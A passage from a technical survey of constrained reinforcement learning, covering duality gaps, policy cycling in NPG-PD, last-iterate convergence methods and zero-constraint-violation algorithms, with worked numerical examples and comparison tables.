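The duality argument for finite CMDPs assumes that the policy class contains all policies. A neural network with few parameters, or a log-linear policy with few features, can represent only some of them, and averaging the occupancy measures of two policies in such a class may give the occupancy measure of a policy outside it. Strong duality can then fail, however large the Slater margin is.

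Ding and colleagues use a result of Paternain and co-authors to limit the damage. Let Φ_θ(λ) be the dual function when the maximum runs only over the restricted class. If the class can approximate every policy to within ε_π, measured as the sum of the differences in action probabilities in the worst state, then under the Slater condition

J_0(π*) ≥ min_λ Φ_θ(λ) ≥ J_0(π*) − Mε_π,

where M depends on the problem. Ding and colleagues call this difference the parametrization gap. They keep the same interval for λ, since the proof of Lemma 3 still works if the strictly feasible policy belongs to the class.

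The parametrization gap compares two optimal values and does not measure how well a feasible policy in the class can do. If the class in the original one-state example with limit 4 contains only the two deterministic policies, the restricted dual function is the larger of 4λ and 10 − 6λ. Its minimum is 4, at λ = 1, so the parametrization gap is zero. But the only feasible policy in the class always goes slow and earns nothing, so the duality gap within the class is 4.

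For restricted policy classes, the first violation rate proved for NPG-PD was slower than CRPO's. Xu and colleagues compared their 1/√T for CRPO with the 1/T^(1/4) that Ding and co-authors had proved for NPG-PD in 2020. The later analysis of NPG-PD also reaches 1/√T, plus an error from the policy class that more updates do not remove.

### Robust CMDPs: a gap despite a strictly safe policy

In a robust CMDP, the worst transition model for the reward may differ from the worst one for a cost. The combined reward c_0 − λc_1 then no longer corresponds to a single occupancy measure, and Kitamura and colleagues identify this as where the usual proof of duality fails.

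Ma and colleagues give a counterexample with two states. Translated into costs, the agent gains reward 1 and incurs cost 1 at every step in the state s_0, and gets neither in s_1. In s_0 it can stay or try to leave. An attempt succeeds with a probability that lies somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and after one step in s_1 the agent always returns. The discount factor is 0.5. If the agent tries to leave with probability x, the worst case for the reward is that leaving is easy, and the worst case for the cost is that leaving is hard:

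J_0 = 1/(0.5 + 0.1875x) and J_1 = 1/(0.5 + 0.0625x).

Eliminating x gives v(d) = d/(3−d) for limits between 16/9 and 2. This function curves upward, so no straight line can touch it from above at a point in between. At d = 1.9 the best feasible policy has a reward of 1.727. The dual optimum lies on the line between the two ends of the curve, at 1.755, so the duality gap is about 0.027. Always trying to leave has a cost of 1.778, which is 0.122 below the limit, so the Slater condition holds. (Ma and colleagues print a gap of 21/22, but for a limit of 1, which no policy in this problem can meet.)

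A policy that randomises only once, at the start, closes this gap. The agent tosses a biased coin before the first step. With probability 0.45 it then tries to leave at every step, and otherwise it stays at every step. Its worst-case cost is 1.9 and its worst-case reward is 1.755, equal to the dual optimum. In an ordinary CMDP, averaging occupancy measures converts such a coin toss into a stationary policy with the same values. In a robust CMDP the conversion depends on the transition model, so a single stationary policy may not match the coin toss in every model. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) describes an earlier primal-dual method that obtains strong duality with a class of categorical randomised policies, but without a bound on the number of iterations.

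Duality can also fail because of the form of the constraint. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the largest cost along a run instead of the discounted sum of costs. This maximum is not linear in the occupancy measure, and the paper shows that the duality gap can be positive even when the Slater condition holds.

A positive gap removes the equality on which the proof for NPG-PD relies, but it does not prove that every primal-dual algorithm fails, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. Even when the equality holds, a policy gradient method can get stuck. Kitamura and colleagues show that, for a fixed λ, the reward gradient in one model and the cost gradient in another can cancel. In their construction, the method can get stuck at a policy whose Lagrangian value is at least 3γ/(16(1−γ)) worse than the best, or about 1.7 at γ = 0.9.

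### Switching methods for robust CMDPs

Both responses to these problems follow one gradient at a time. Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), the method of Ma and colleagues, treats the reward as another constraint. It takes a step to reduce a worst-case cost when that cost is too high, or to raise the reward when it has fallen too far below a threshold d_0. If everything is within the tolerance, it saves the policy and sets d_0 to that policy's reward. The printed pseudocode lists no policy update in this last case, so a literal implementation with exact values would stay at the first policy that passes.

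The guarantee does not use a Slater margin, but it requires estimates of the worst-case values that are accurate to order 1/√T, and every policy must visit every state with some minimum frequency under its worst-case model. The method of Ma and colleagues needs about 1/ε² updates with 1/ε² samples each, or 1/ε⁴ samples in total. The remaining error, which is proportional to the diameter of the set of models, affects both the violation and the gap because the tolerance has to include it.

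Kitamura and colleagues had earlier proposed a method called EpiRC-PGS to avoid the failures of the Lagrangian approach. It starts from the epigraph form of the problem: find the highest reward level b_0 for which some policy satisfies both J_0 ≥ b_0 and all the cost limits. For a given b_0, an inner loop minimises

max{ b_0 − J_0(π), J_1(π) − d_1, …, J_m(π) − d_m }

by stepping on whichever term is largest. An outer loop finds b_0 by bisection, raising it when the minimum is at most zero and lowering it otherwise. The assumptions are a feasible policy, accurate worst-case values and gradients, and a positive starting probability for every state. Kitamura and colleagues claimed an ε-optimal policy after about 1/ε⁴ evaluations, up to logarithms.

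They have since withdrawn that rate. Their proof needed every stationary point of the inner problem to be optimal, but according to an erratum, the argument for this used a false identity. The epigraph form is still correct, and so is the bisection if another method can solve the inner problem.

Projected subgradient descent itself can fail, not just the proof. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh et al., 2026) constructs a problem with three states, two actions and two transition models in which a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505 is a strict local minimum, although another policy has a worst-case cost of 0.1. If the method starts at the worse policy and takes small steps, it never escapes. The paper also proves that finding an ε-optimal policy for a robust CMDP can be NP-hard, even when the worst case can be chosen separately for each state-action pair,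 a condition that makes ordinary robust MDPs tractable.

Unless P = NP, an efficient method for robust CMDPs therefore needs an assumption that excludes the hard cases, or must accept an error that does not vanish, as RRPO does. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) criticises the bisection because it takes many samples and can fail when value estimates are noisy, and points to a mirror-descent method by Ganguly and co-authors that avoids it. Avoiding the bisection addresses the noise, but the hardness result applies to any algorithm, including this one.

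## Averaged, sampled and final policies

Both algorithms produce a sequence of policies, and the user must choose which one to run. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that practitioners who use primal-dual methods deploy the final policy, although the standard guarantees do not cover it.

### What each theorem covers

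Theorem 9 bounds how far NPG-PD's average cost exceeds the limit. Suppose the iterates in the one-state example alternated between playing fast 20 per cent and 60 per cent of the time. Their costs would be 2 and 6, which average to the limit of 4. The average gap and the violation in the theorem would both be zero, although every second policy would exceed the limit by 2. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) calls sums that allow such cancellation weak regret. Its strong regret adds up only the positive parts, Σ_t [J_0(π*) − J_0(π_t)]_+ and Σ_t [J_1(π_t) − d]_+.

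CRPO's violation bound covers every policy in N_0, but its reward bound covers only their average. Theorem 1 gives no bound for the iterates at which CRPO took a cost step.

CRPO can nevertheless return a single policy with both guarantees, without extra samples, by choosing the member of N_0 with the highest estimated reward instead of a random one. The best member's reward is at least the average, and all members are within the constraint tolerance. Choosing by estimated reward adds at most twice the critic's error, which has the same order as the rest of the bound.

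This selection may not work for NPG-PD, because a run may contain no policy that meets both criteria. For example, in the one-state run with the step sizes of Theorem 9, the cost fell from near 10 to almost 0 in one step.

### How to run an average

One way to use NPG-PD's guarantee is to draw an iterate at random before each episode and follow it until the episode ends. The expected reward and cost, taken over both the draw and the episode, then equal the averages in the theorem. The guarantee does not protect a user who draws once and keeps that policy, since it may be one of the unsafe iterates.

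Drawing a new policy for each episode requires storing all the iterates. Theorem 9 requires 49 million updates for a gap of 0.1, so a problem with 2,000 state-action pairs would need about 98 billion stored numbers. Drawing policies this way also makes the outcomes vary more. In the one-state example, a policy that plays fast 40 per cent of the time has an expected discounted cost of 4 with a standard deviation of 1.1. Playing fast throughout 40 per cent of episodes and slow throughout the rest has the same expected cost but a standard deviation of 4.9.

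The alternative is to average the occupancy measures q_t of the iterates and recover one stationary policy from the result:

π̄(a|s) = Σ_t q_t(s,a) / Σ_t Σ_a' q_t(s,a').

Averaging the iterates' occupancy measures weights each iterate's action probabilities in state s by how often that iterate visits s. In a tabular problem, the user does not need to store the iterates. They can run each one until a random stopping time, add the final state-action pair to a running tally, and at the end divide each pair's count by the total for its state. For a fixed γ, a tally of order |S||A|/ε² pairs reduces the sampling error to ε.

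Averaging the action probabilities with equal weights, by contrast, can turn feasible policies into one that violates the constraint. In the two-state example of Ding and colleagues, it turns the two feasible policies into the coin-tossing policy, which exceeds the limit, just as averaging their parameters did. The policy that rarely reaches the second state usually takes the costly action there, so equal weighting gives its action probabilities in that state too much influence. With only one state, the two kinds of averaging give the same policy.

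### Why NPG-PD circles the optimum

The cycling is easiest to analyse when the steps are very small, so that time is effectively continuous. Let z be the log-odds of playing fast and σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)) the corresponding probability. In the one-state example, NPG-PD then follows

dz/dt = 10α(1−λ) and dλ/dt = β(10σ(z) − 4).

Differentiating shows that the following quantity never changes:

H(z,λ) = β(10 log(1+e^z) − 4z) + 10α(λ²/2 − λ).

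H is convex, and its minimum is at the solution, p = 0.4 and λ = 1. Every other path is a closed curve around that point, so the policy cycles and never converges to the solution. For α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the cost ranges from 1.2 to 7.4 on the curve that just touches λ = 0. The average cost over a full cycle is exactly 4, because λ returns to its starting value.

Finite step sizes make this worse. Each step follows the tangent to the curve, and the convex function H never falls below its tangent plane, so a step cannot reduce H. The iterates therefore spiral outward until the projection of λ onto its interval pushes them back.

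In the run with α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, whose first five iterates appeared earlier, λ returns to 0 at iteration 18 and stays there until the cost exceeds 4 again. At iteration 26 the iterates are almost back to their values at iteration 1, and the cycle then repeats about every 25 iterations.

| Iterations 0 to 24 | Value |
|---|---|
| Costs of individual policies | 0.16 to 8.1 |
| Average cost and average reward | 3.26 |
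| Average optimality gap | 0.74 |
| Violation of the average | 0 |
| Average of the positive excesses | 1.07 |
| Policies above the limit | 9 of 25 |

The individual policies still oscillate with the smaller multiplier steps in Theorem 9, because α stays fixed and the swings in z grow with α/β. In a long run, about 40 per cent of the iterates play fast almost always and 60 per cent almost never. One cycle takes about 4.2√T iterations, so a run of a million updates contains about 240 cycles. A longer run contains more complete cycles, which makes the average more accurate, but the final policy still depends on where in a cycle the run stops.

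### Adding friction

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, propose two methods whose policies converge. The regularized method, RPG-PD, adds τ(entropy of the policy + λ²/2) to the Lagrangian. Entropy rewards the policy for keeping its choices random, and the λ² term pulls the multiplier toward zero. In the one-state example the equations become

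dz/dt = 10α(1 − λ − τz) and dλ/dt = β(10σ(z) − 4 − τλ).

The terms with τ damp the motion, so the path spirals inward. It converges to a point where the cost slightly exceeds the limit, by τλ. For τ = 0.08, the cost settles at 4.08.

In discrete time, the iterates converge only if the friction overcomes the outward push of the steps. With α = 0.05, β = 0.1 and τ = 0.08 it does not, and near the resting point the distance from it grows by about 4 per cent per iteration. With both step sizes ten times smaller, the distance halves about every 390 iterations.

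The rate is slow because the step size must be small compared with τ, τ must be small to limit the bias, and the distance shrinks at a rate proportional to the step size times τ. The proof uses a step size of order ε⁴ and τ of order ε², which gives 1/ε⁶ iterations, up to logarithmic factors. It assumes one constraint, a Slater policy and exact values, and it keeps every action's probability above a small minimum. Müller and colleagues remove the minimum on action probabilities and allow several constraints, for problems with a fixed horizon.

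### Using a predicted gradient

The optimistic method, OPG-PD, first predicts the next policy and multiplier from the previous gradient, then updates them using the gradient at the predicted point. On a closed curve, the direction at a point further along is turned slightly inward, which is enough to cancel the outward drift. Ding and colleagues prove that about log²(1/ε) iterations suffice, assuming that a Slater policy exists, every state has a positive starting probability, and all optimal policies have the same state visitation distribution.

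The constants behind this rate can be very poor. In the one-state example, the theorem allows a step of at most 0.000125 and guarantees that the squared distance shrinks by a fraction of about 3 · 10⁻¹⁵ · c² per iteration, where c is a problem-dependent constant that the theorem does not specify. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, the method converged with steps between 0.05 and 0.2, so the poor constants probably reflect the proof more than the method.

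Noise is a more serious concern. According to *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2026), the last iterate of the plain optimistic method may fail to converge when the gradients are noisy, even in bilinear problems. A single-state CMDP is a bilinear problem when the policy is written in probabilities. The logarithmic rate therefore holds for exact gradients and does not give a sample count.

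### Last-policy guarantees from samples

Mondal and Aggarwal (2024), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs*, add entropy and quadratic regularization to PD-ANPG, their accelerated natural policy gradient method. The resulting method, PDR-ANPG, keeps PD-ANPG's assumptions and needs about 1/ε⁴ samples for the final policy when the policy class is rich enough to leave no approximation error.

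Their average-policy method, PD-ANPG, needs about 1/ε² samples. PDR-ANPG, which guarantees the last policy, needs more by a factor of about 1/ε², or 10,000 at ε = 0.01. This is the closest available comparison for how many extra samples a last-policy guarantee requires. CRPO, which can return its best acceptable policy, has the same dependence on ε as PDR-ANPG. PD-ANPG's advantage over CRPO in the power of ε therefore disappears if the user wants a single policy and cannot average occupancy measures.

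The violation bound for PDR-ANPG still lets violations in some training runs cancel against slack in others, because it bounds the final policy's signed excess in expectation over the randomness of training. If half of all runs ended 1 above the limit and half ended 1 below it, the expected excess would be zero. The sampled version of RPG-PD has a bound of the same form, but its proof also bounds the expected distance from the regularized solution, which limits how far individual runs can stray.

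### Solving a subproblem for each multiplier

Another approach is to change the objective so that its maximiser is unique and solve it nearly completely before each multiplier update. In the one-state example, the ordinary Lagrangian has no unique maximiser at λ*. Lu and colleagues use the augmented Lagrangian, which in the cost notation is

J_0(π) − (κ/2)[J_1(π) − d + λ/κ]_+² + λ²/(2κ),

with a penalty weight κ > 0. At λ = 1, its only maximum in the example is at a cost of exactly 4. The method needs about 1/ε² such subproblems and 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations in total.

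*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* uses entropy regularization instead. For a fixed λ, the best policy in the example takes the fast action with probability σ((1−λ)/τ), which varies smoothly with λ. If an inner loop solves each regularized problem accurately, the final policy needs about 1/ε² gradient evaluations. A version with one policy step per multiplier step needs 1/ε⁵, or 1/ε^3.5 if it starts from an accurate solution of the first subproblem. With K inner steps the exponent is 2 + 3/2^K, so three steps reduce it to 2.375. These rates replace the slower 1/ε⁷ stated with Theorem 9. None of these results requires every state to have a positive starting probability.

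| Method | Rate for the final policy | Unit | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPG-PD | 1/ε⁶ | iterations, exact values | one constraint; Slater condition |
| OPG-PD | log²(1/ε) | iterations, exact values | Slater condition; unique optimal state visits; every state a possible start |
| PDR-ANPG | 1/ε⁴ | samples | one constraint; Slater condition; Fisher eigenvalues bounded below; complete policy class |
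| Augmented Lagrangian | 1/ε⁶ | gradient evaluations | every state a possible start |
| Entropy, one policy step | 1/ε⁵ or 1/ε^3.5 | gradient evaluations | accurate first subproblem for the faster rate |
| Entropy, full inner loop | 1/ε² | gradient evaluations | accurate solution of every subproblem |

Except for PDR-ANPG, the rates leave out the cost of estimating values or gradients from data.

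### Regret bounds that forbid cancellation

An algorithm whose final policy converges can still violate the constraints during learning. For an agent that learns in the real environment, strong regret is the more relevant measure because constraint slack in one episode does not undo an accident in another.

Müller and colleagues gave the first primal-dual method with strong regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Its regret bound is about T^0.93 over T episodes, so the bound on average violation shrinks only like T^(−0.07), and reducing it tenfold takes about 2 · 10¹⁴ times as many episodes. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and Castiglioni, 2024) improves the regret bound to √T, up to logarithmic factors, so the same reduction takes about a hundred times as many episodes. An earlier Lagrangian method in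 *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* also reaches √T, but Müller and colleagues consider it to require too much computation.

How much cancellation a bound hides depends partly on where the randomness enters. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) originally cycles through several policies in a fixed order, and some of them may have costs above the limit. Drawing one of these policies at random in each episode instead gives a bound of order √T, up to logarithms, without cancellation across episodes. The episodes may look much the same as before, but the strong regret then compares the limit with the expected cost of the random draw.

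CRPO has a bound of this kind too, although Xu and colleagues do not state it. Take one constraint and exact values. By strong duality, a policy that exceeds the limit by at most η earns at most λ*η more than π*. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) uses the same fact for one-step decision problems. Putting it into the budget inequality from the proof of Theorem 1 gives

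Σ_{t∈N_1} [J_1(π_t) − d] ≤ B + λ*η|N_0|,

where N_1 is the set of cost steps. Both terms on the right are of order √T, and the policies in N_0 add at most ηT, which is also of order √T. The total positive excess over all T iterates therefore grows like √T. But CRPO has to run each policy many times to evaluate it. If it used about T episodes per policy, the total excess over N = T² episodes would grow like N^(3/4), compared with √N for the method of Stradi and colleagues.

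### The last policy of a switching method

There seems to be no published last-policy theorem for CRPO or similar methods in CMDPs. With one constraint and exact values, the last policy's violation is straightforward to bound. A cost step never raises the cost. A reward step starts from a policy whose cost exceeds the limit by at most the tolerance η, and it changes the cost by an amount of order α. So once any policy is within the tolerance, all later ones, including the last, exceed the limit by at most η plus an amount of order α.

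The reward half is harder, because a cost step can lower the reward by more than the next reward step regains. *Optimization via First-Order Switching Methods* (Upadhyay, Moon and Hashemi, 2025) studies optimistic switching and a "soft" switch for general constrained optimisation. These methods may reduce the oscillation, but the paper's analysis does not cover CMDPs.

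## Achieving zero constraint violation

The theorems for CRPO and NPG-PD allow the cost to exceed the limit d by a small error. If no excess is acceptable, the user can solve the problem with a stricter limit d − κ, where κ is at least as large as the error. A policy that exceeds the stricter limit by at most κ still satisfies the original one.

### What a stricter limit costs

A stricter limit can lower the best achievable reward. To bound the loss, let π̄ be a policy with cost at most d − ξ, and suppose κ ≤ ξ. Average the occupancy measures of π* and π̄ with weights 1 − κ/ξ and κ/ξ. Costs are linear in the occupancy measure, so the resulting policy has a cost of at most

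(1 − κ/ξ)d + (κ/ξ)(d − ξ) = d − κ.

It therefore meets the stricter limit. Its reward is lower than that of π* by

(κ/ξ)(J_0(π*) − J_0(π̄)) ≤ κ/(ξ(1−γ)).

The best policy under the stricter limit, π_κ, loses no more reward than this mixture. It loses at least λ*κ, because λ* is the slope of the line that bounds the best achievable reward from above. With several constraints, π̄ must be strictly below every limit, and the largest ratio κ_i/ξ_i determines the weight.

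In the one-state example with limit 4, the always-slow policy has margin ξ = 4. For κ = 0.5, the mixture puts weight 1/8 on always slow and plays fast with probability 0.35. Its cost and reward are both 3.5, so the stricter limit lowers the reward by 0.5. This equals λ*κ, while the general bound gives 1.25. In the small-margin version, where fast has a cost of 0.01 per step and λ* = 100, a κ of only 0.005 lowers the reward by the same 0.5.

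This gives a general way to convert a relaxed guarantee into a strict one. Suppose a method needs N(ε) samples to bring the gap and the violation below ε. Running it with limit d − κ and accuracy κ, where κ = εξ(1−γ)/2, gives a policy that satisfies the original limit. Its gap is at most κ + ε/2, which is at most ε because ξ ≤ 1/(1−γ).

The conversion keeps the exponent of ε but adds a factor that depends on the Slater margin ξ. If N(ε) grows like 1/ε², the sample count rises by a factor of 4/(ξ(1−γ))², and if it grows like 1/ε⁴, by 16/(ξ(1−γ))⁴. In the one-state example, these factors are 25 and 625. If N also depends on the Slater margin, the count rises further because the stricter problem has a margin of only ξ − κ.

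### NPG-PD with a stricter limit

Ding and colleagues apply this idea to NPG-PD with exact gradients in Corollary 12. For ε < ξ/2, they choose κ of order ε and keep the step sizes of Theorem 9. After O(1/ε²) updates, the average gap is O(ε) and the average cost does not exceed the limit.

Their proof restricts κ to less than ξ/2, so the stricter problem has a margin of more than ξ/2. They double the upper end of the interval for the multiplier to 4/((1−γ)ξ) to allow for this. The argument behind Theorem 9 then bounds the average gap relative to π_κ, plus λ times the average excess over d − κ, by an error E of order 1/√T. They switch the comparison from π_κ to π*, which adds at most 2κ/((1−γ)ξ), twice the bound from the mixture. The result is

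(1/T) Σ_t [J_0(π*) − J_0(π_t)] + λ · (1/T) Σ_t (J_1(π_t) − d) ≤ E + 2κ/((1−γ)ξ) − λκ.

For λ = 4/((1−γ)ξ), the last two terms sum to −2κ/((1−γ)ξ). Once T is large enough that E is at most 2κ/((1−γ)ξ), the right-hand side is at most zero. Since λ > λ*, the reasoning of Lemma 4 then shows that the average cost is at most d.

The constant in the corollary's O(ε) includes a factor of 1/((1−γ)ξ) from the lost reward. Bringing the gap itself below ε requires κ of order (1−γ)ξε and, when the margin is small, on the order of 1/((1−γ)⁶ξ⁴ε²) updates.

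In the one-state example, Theorem 9 required about 2 million updates to bring both the gap and the violation to at most 0.5. For a gap of 0.5 and no violation, the lost reward and the convergence error together must stay below 0.5. This takes about 6.4 million updates if κ = 0.22 and the algorithm uses the margin of 0.71 that gave the smallest constant.

The user has to choose κ before the run, from a proved bound on the violation that may be far too large. In this example, the bound is 5.7 for T = 10,000. No policy can have a cost that far below the limit, so the stricter problem would have no solution. The guarantee still covers only the average over the run.

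### CRPO with a stricter limit

The adjustment is simpler for CRPO because it tests the cost of each policy before recording it. The result below follows from the budget inequality in the proof of Theorem 1, not from a published theorem on zero violation.

Suppose CRPO runs with limit d − κ and tolerance η, and its cost estimates are always within e of the true costs. A policy enters N_0 only if its estimated cost is at most d − κ + η, so its true cost is at most d − κ + η + e. Setting κ = η + e makes this bound equal to d, so every policy in N_0 satisfies the original limit. The condition for entering N_0 becomes J̄_1 ≤ d − e, so the user only has to subtract the estimation error from the limit.

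With exact values, this is CRPO with zero tolerance on the original limit. When no policy was strictly safe, zero tolerance could leave N_0 empty. A positive Slater margin prevents this if the steps are small enough, because the proof can compare the iterates with π_κ instead of π*. CRPO takes a cost step only when the cost is above d, and the cost of π_κ is at most d − κ, so each cost step still uses up at least κ of the budget B. If κ ≥ B/T, the average gap of N_0 relative to π_κ is at most κ. Relative to π*, it is therefore at most

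κ + κ/(ξ(1−γ)).

In the exact case, κ appears only in the proof, so the user can run the algorithm without knowing ξ. The guarantee requires B/T ≤ ξ, since otherwise π_κ might not exist.

The table shows the earlier runs repeated with zero tolerance, starting from equal probabilities. The last column gives the bound for a long run, 2 · 12.5α.

| Policy step α | Costs it alternates between | Cost of the returned policy | Optimality gap | Bound on the gap |
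|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.0 and 3.78 | 3.78 | 0.22 | 1.25 |
| 0.01 | 4.01 and 3.78 | 3.78 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 4.01 and 3.99 | 3.99 | 0.01 | 0.025 |

All three returned policies are feasible, and the gap shrinks to zero as the steps get smaller. With a tolerance of 0.5, the smaller steps produced policies that violated the limit by up to 0.48.

Unlike CRPO's published bound, the bound for strict feasibility depends on the Slater margin. In the small-margin example, where even the always-fast policy met the relaxed target for ε = 0.5, achieving a gap of 0.5 without any violation requires κ + 100κ ≤ 0.5, so κ can be at most about 0.005. With the Hoeffding bound and exact values, the required number of updates rises from about 14,000 to 141 million. If the number of samples grows as 1/κ⁴, it rises by a factor of about 10⁸.

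*A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) proves that the Slater condition is necessary for zero violation in its setting, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset. A simple case shows why data alone may not be enough. Suppose two actions cause an accident with unknown probabilities, and the limit on accident probability equals the lower one. The agent can satisfy the limit only by always choosing the safer action. But the two probabilities can be arbitrarily close, so no fixed number of observations can reliably identify that action. If some policy satisfies the limit with a positive margin, the agent can choose a policy that remains safe despite small estimation errors.

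### Faster convergence allows a smaller adjustment

The tightening κ must be large enough to offset the convergence error, so a method with a smaller error can use a smaller κ. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proposed Policy Mirror Descent-Primal Dual (PMD-PD) in *Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs with Provable Fast Global Convergence*. With exact values, its average gap and violation both shrink like log(T)/T, compared with 1/√T for NPG-PD.

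PMD-PD has two loops. For each multiplier, an inner loop takes several natural policy gradient steps, with a penalty on the KL divergence from the previous policy. This penalty limits how far the policy moves, but does not pull it toward uniform choices as the entropy term in RPG-PD does. The weight on the cost is not λ_k itself but

λ_k + β(J_1(π_k) − d).

The added term makes the policy respond to the current excess cost before the multiplier has grown. In the one-state example with β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the initial multiplier is 0 and the excess cost is 1, so the weight is 1. Reward and cost then cancel, and the policy does not change in its first step, whereas NPG-PD would have raised the cost. After the next multiplier update the weight is 2, and the policy shifts probability toward slow.

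The outer loop updates the multiplier by

λ_{k+1} = max{ −β(J_1(π_{k+1}) − d), λ_k + β(J_1(π_{k+1}) − d) }.

The maximum keeps both the multiplier and the weight on the cost nonnegative. The interval has no upper bound, so the basic version can run without a known value of ξ. It also does not require every state to have a positive starting probability. Liu and colleagues point out that this requirement suits safety problems poorly, because an agent should avoid dangerous states even at the start.

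PMD-PD-Zero, the zero-violation version, does need ξ. It tightens the limit by κ = b/K, where K is the number of outer iterations and b is a constant that depends on ξ. If K ≥ 2b/ξ, the average cost stays within the original limit, and the tightening adds at most 2b/(Kξ(1−γ)) to the gap. This term shrinks like 1/K, as does the rest of the bound, so the overall rate remains log(T)/T.

Liu and colleagues also analyse a version with sampled values and a generative model. It uses about 1/ε outer iterations, a logarithmic number of inner steps per iteration, and about 1/ε² sampled trajectories per value estimate, for a total of about 1/ε³ samples. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal, 2022) lists this as a zero-violation result, although Liu and colleagues' theorem allows a violation of up to ε. Applying the theorem to a stricter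 limit would give zero violation with the same power of ε, but the sample count would also depend on the margin.

### General policies, simulators and fixed datasets

Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal's method, C-NPG-PDA, combines a stricter limit with a sampled form of NPG-PD for general policies. It needs the same smoothness and Fisher-matrix conditions as PD-ANPG. If the policy class is incomplete, κ must cover part of its approximation error as well as the convergence error. That part of κ, and the reward lost to it, do not shrink to zero with more data.

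The published sample complexity was (1−γ)^(−6)ε^(−4). According to Mondal and Aggarwal, this was an error, and the corrected rate is (1−γ)^(−8)ε^(−4). The corrected paper gives the number of trajectories as being of order

m⁴Λ² / (ξ²(1−γ)⁶ε⁴),

where m is the number of constraints and Λ = 2/((1−γ)ξ) is the upper end of the multiplier interval. Λ² supplies the remaining factor of 1/(1−γ)² and brings the dependence on the margin to 1/ξ⁴. Even this understates the effect of a small margin. Substituting the stated number of updates into the formula for κ leaves a term of order ε/ξ in the gap, which the theorem counts as O(ε). The zero-violation guarantee again covers the average over the iterates.

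With a generative model and a finite state space, a lower power of 1/ε is possible. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the Conservative Stochastic Primal-Dual Algorithm (CSPDA). It searches over occupancy measures instead of policy parameters. One multiplier enforces the cost limit, and another set enforces the balance equations for visits. Each iteration queries the simulator for one next state, and the total is about

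|S||A| / (ξ²(1−γ)⁶ε²)

samples for an ordinary CMDP, up to logarithms and the number of constraints.

CSPDA needs slack for two kinds of error. The averaged variable may violate the cost limit, and it may also fail to balance, so that it is not the occupancy measure of any policy. The policy recovered from it then visits states with slightly different frequencies than the variable specifies, which changes the cost. Bai and colleagues therefore choose κ so that the averaged variable satisfies the limit with a margin, and show that this margin covers the change in cost. The result is a single policy whose expected cost, averaged over the randomness of training, stays within the limit. As with PDR-ANPG, slack in some training runs can offset violations in others.

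Bai and colleagues also list Triple-Q, a method by Wei, Liu and Ying that achieves zero violation without a generative model. Its rate is 1/ε⁵, with a factor of (1−γ)^(−18.5) after Bai and colleagues convert it from problems with a fixed number of steps.

The offline method, Deviation-controlled Primal-Dual Learning (DPDL), cannot request any new data. Its sample requirement depends on a concentrability coefficient C*, which measures how well the dataset covers the state-action pairs that matter for the optimal policy. If the Slater condition holds and the user has some prior knowledge of C*, about

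min{|S||A|, |S| + m} · C* / ((1−γ)⁴ε²)

samples suffice for an ε-optimal policy with zero violation. If the data rarely include an action that the optimal policy uses often, C* is large. DPDL cannot correct this by exploring, but learning from an existing dataset also creates no new risk until someone deploys the policy.

| Method | Setting | Rate | What satisfies the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPG-PD, stricter limit | tabular, exact gradients | 1/ε² updates | average over the run |
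| CRPO, stricter limit (derived above) | tabular, critic | 1/ε⁴ transitions | every policy in N_0, if all estimates are accurate |
| PMD-PD-Zero | tabular, exact values | (1/ε) log(1/ε) updates | average over the run |
| C-NPG-PDA | general policies | 1/((1−γ)⁸ε⁴) trajectories | average over the run |
| CSPDA | tabular, generative model | 1/((1−γ)⁶ε²) samples | returned policy, on average over training |
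| DPDL | tabular, fixed dataset | 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples | returned policy |

The rates omit logarithmic factors and the dependence on the margin, the size of the table and the dataset. They do not rank the methods, which differ in their access to data and their guarantees.

### Staying safe while learning

A safe final policy is enough when training takes place in a simulator. When an agent learns on a real machine, every policy it tries during training must also be safe. Before it has any data, the agent cannot identify a safe policy, so it must be given one.

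A known strictly safe policy π̄ also allows some exploration. No cost exceeds 1/(1−γ), so the agent can follow an untested policy in a fraction

w = ξ / (1/(1−γ) − d + ξ)

of its episodes, chosen at random, and π̄ in the rest. Even if the untested policy has the highest possible cost, the expected cost over this random choice is at most d. In the one-state example, w is 0.4. In the small-margin example it is 0.005, so the agent could explore in only one episode out of 200. As it learns more about the costs, it can replace the worst-case cost with a tighter upper bound and explore more often. The limit holds only on average over the random choice, not in each episode.

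Liu, Zhou and co-authors studied learning of this kind in an earlier paper, *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, from which PMD-PD-Zero takes its pessimistic limit. Bai and colleagues list that paper's OptPess-PrimalDual algorithm with about |S|³|A|/(ξ²(1−γ)⁴ε²) samples and an average violation of order ε². Over about 1/ε² episodes, the total violation therefore stays bounded, up to logarithms, though the algorithm may violate the limit early on. Bounded violation is weaker than zero violation, for which the agent needs a safe policy from the first episode.

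### A barrier instead of a multiplier

Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, analyse a primal-only method that keeps its policies feasible throughout learning with high probability. It does not switch between reward and cost steps. Instead it maximises

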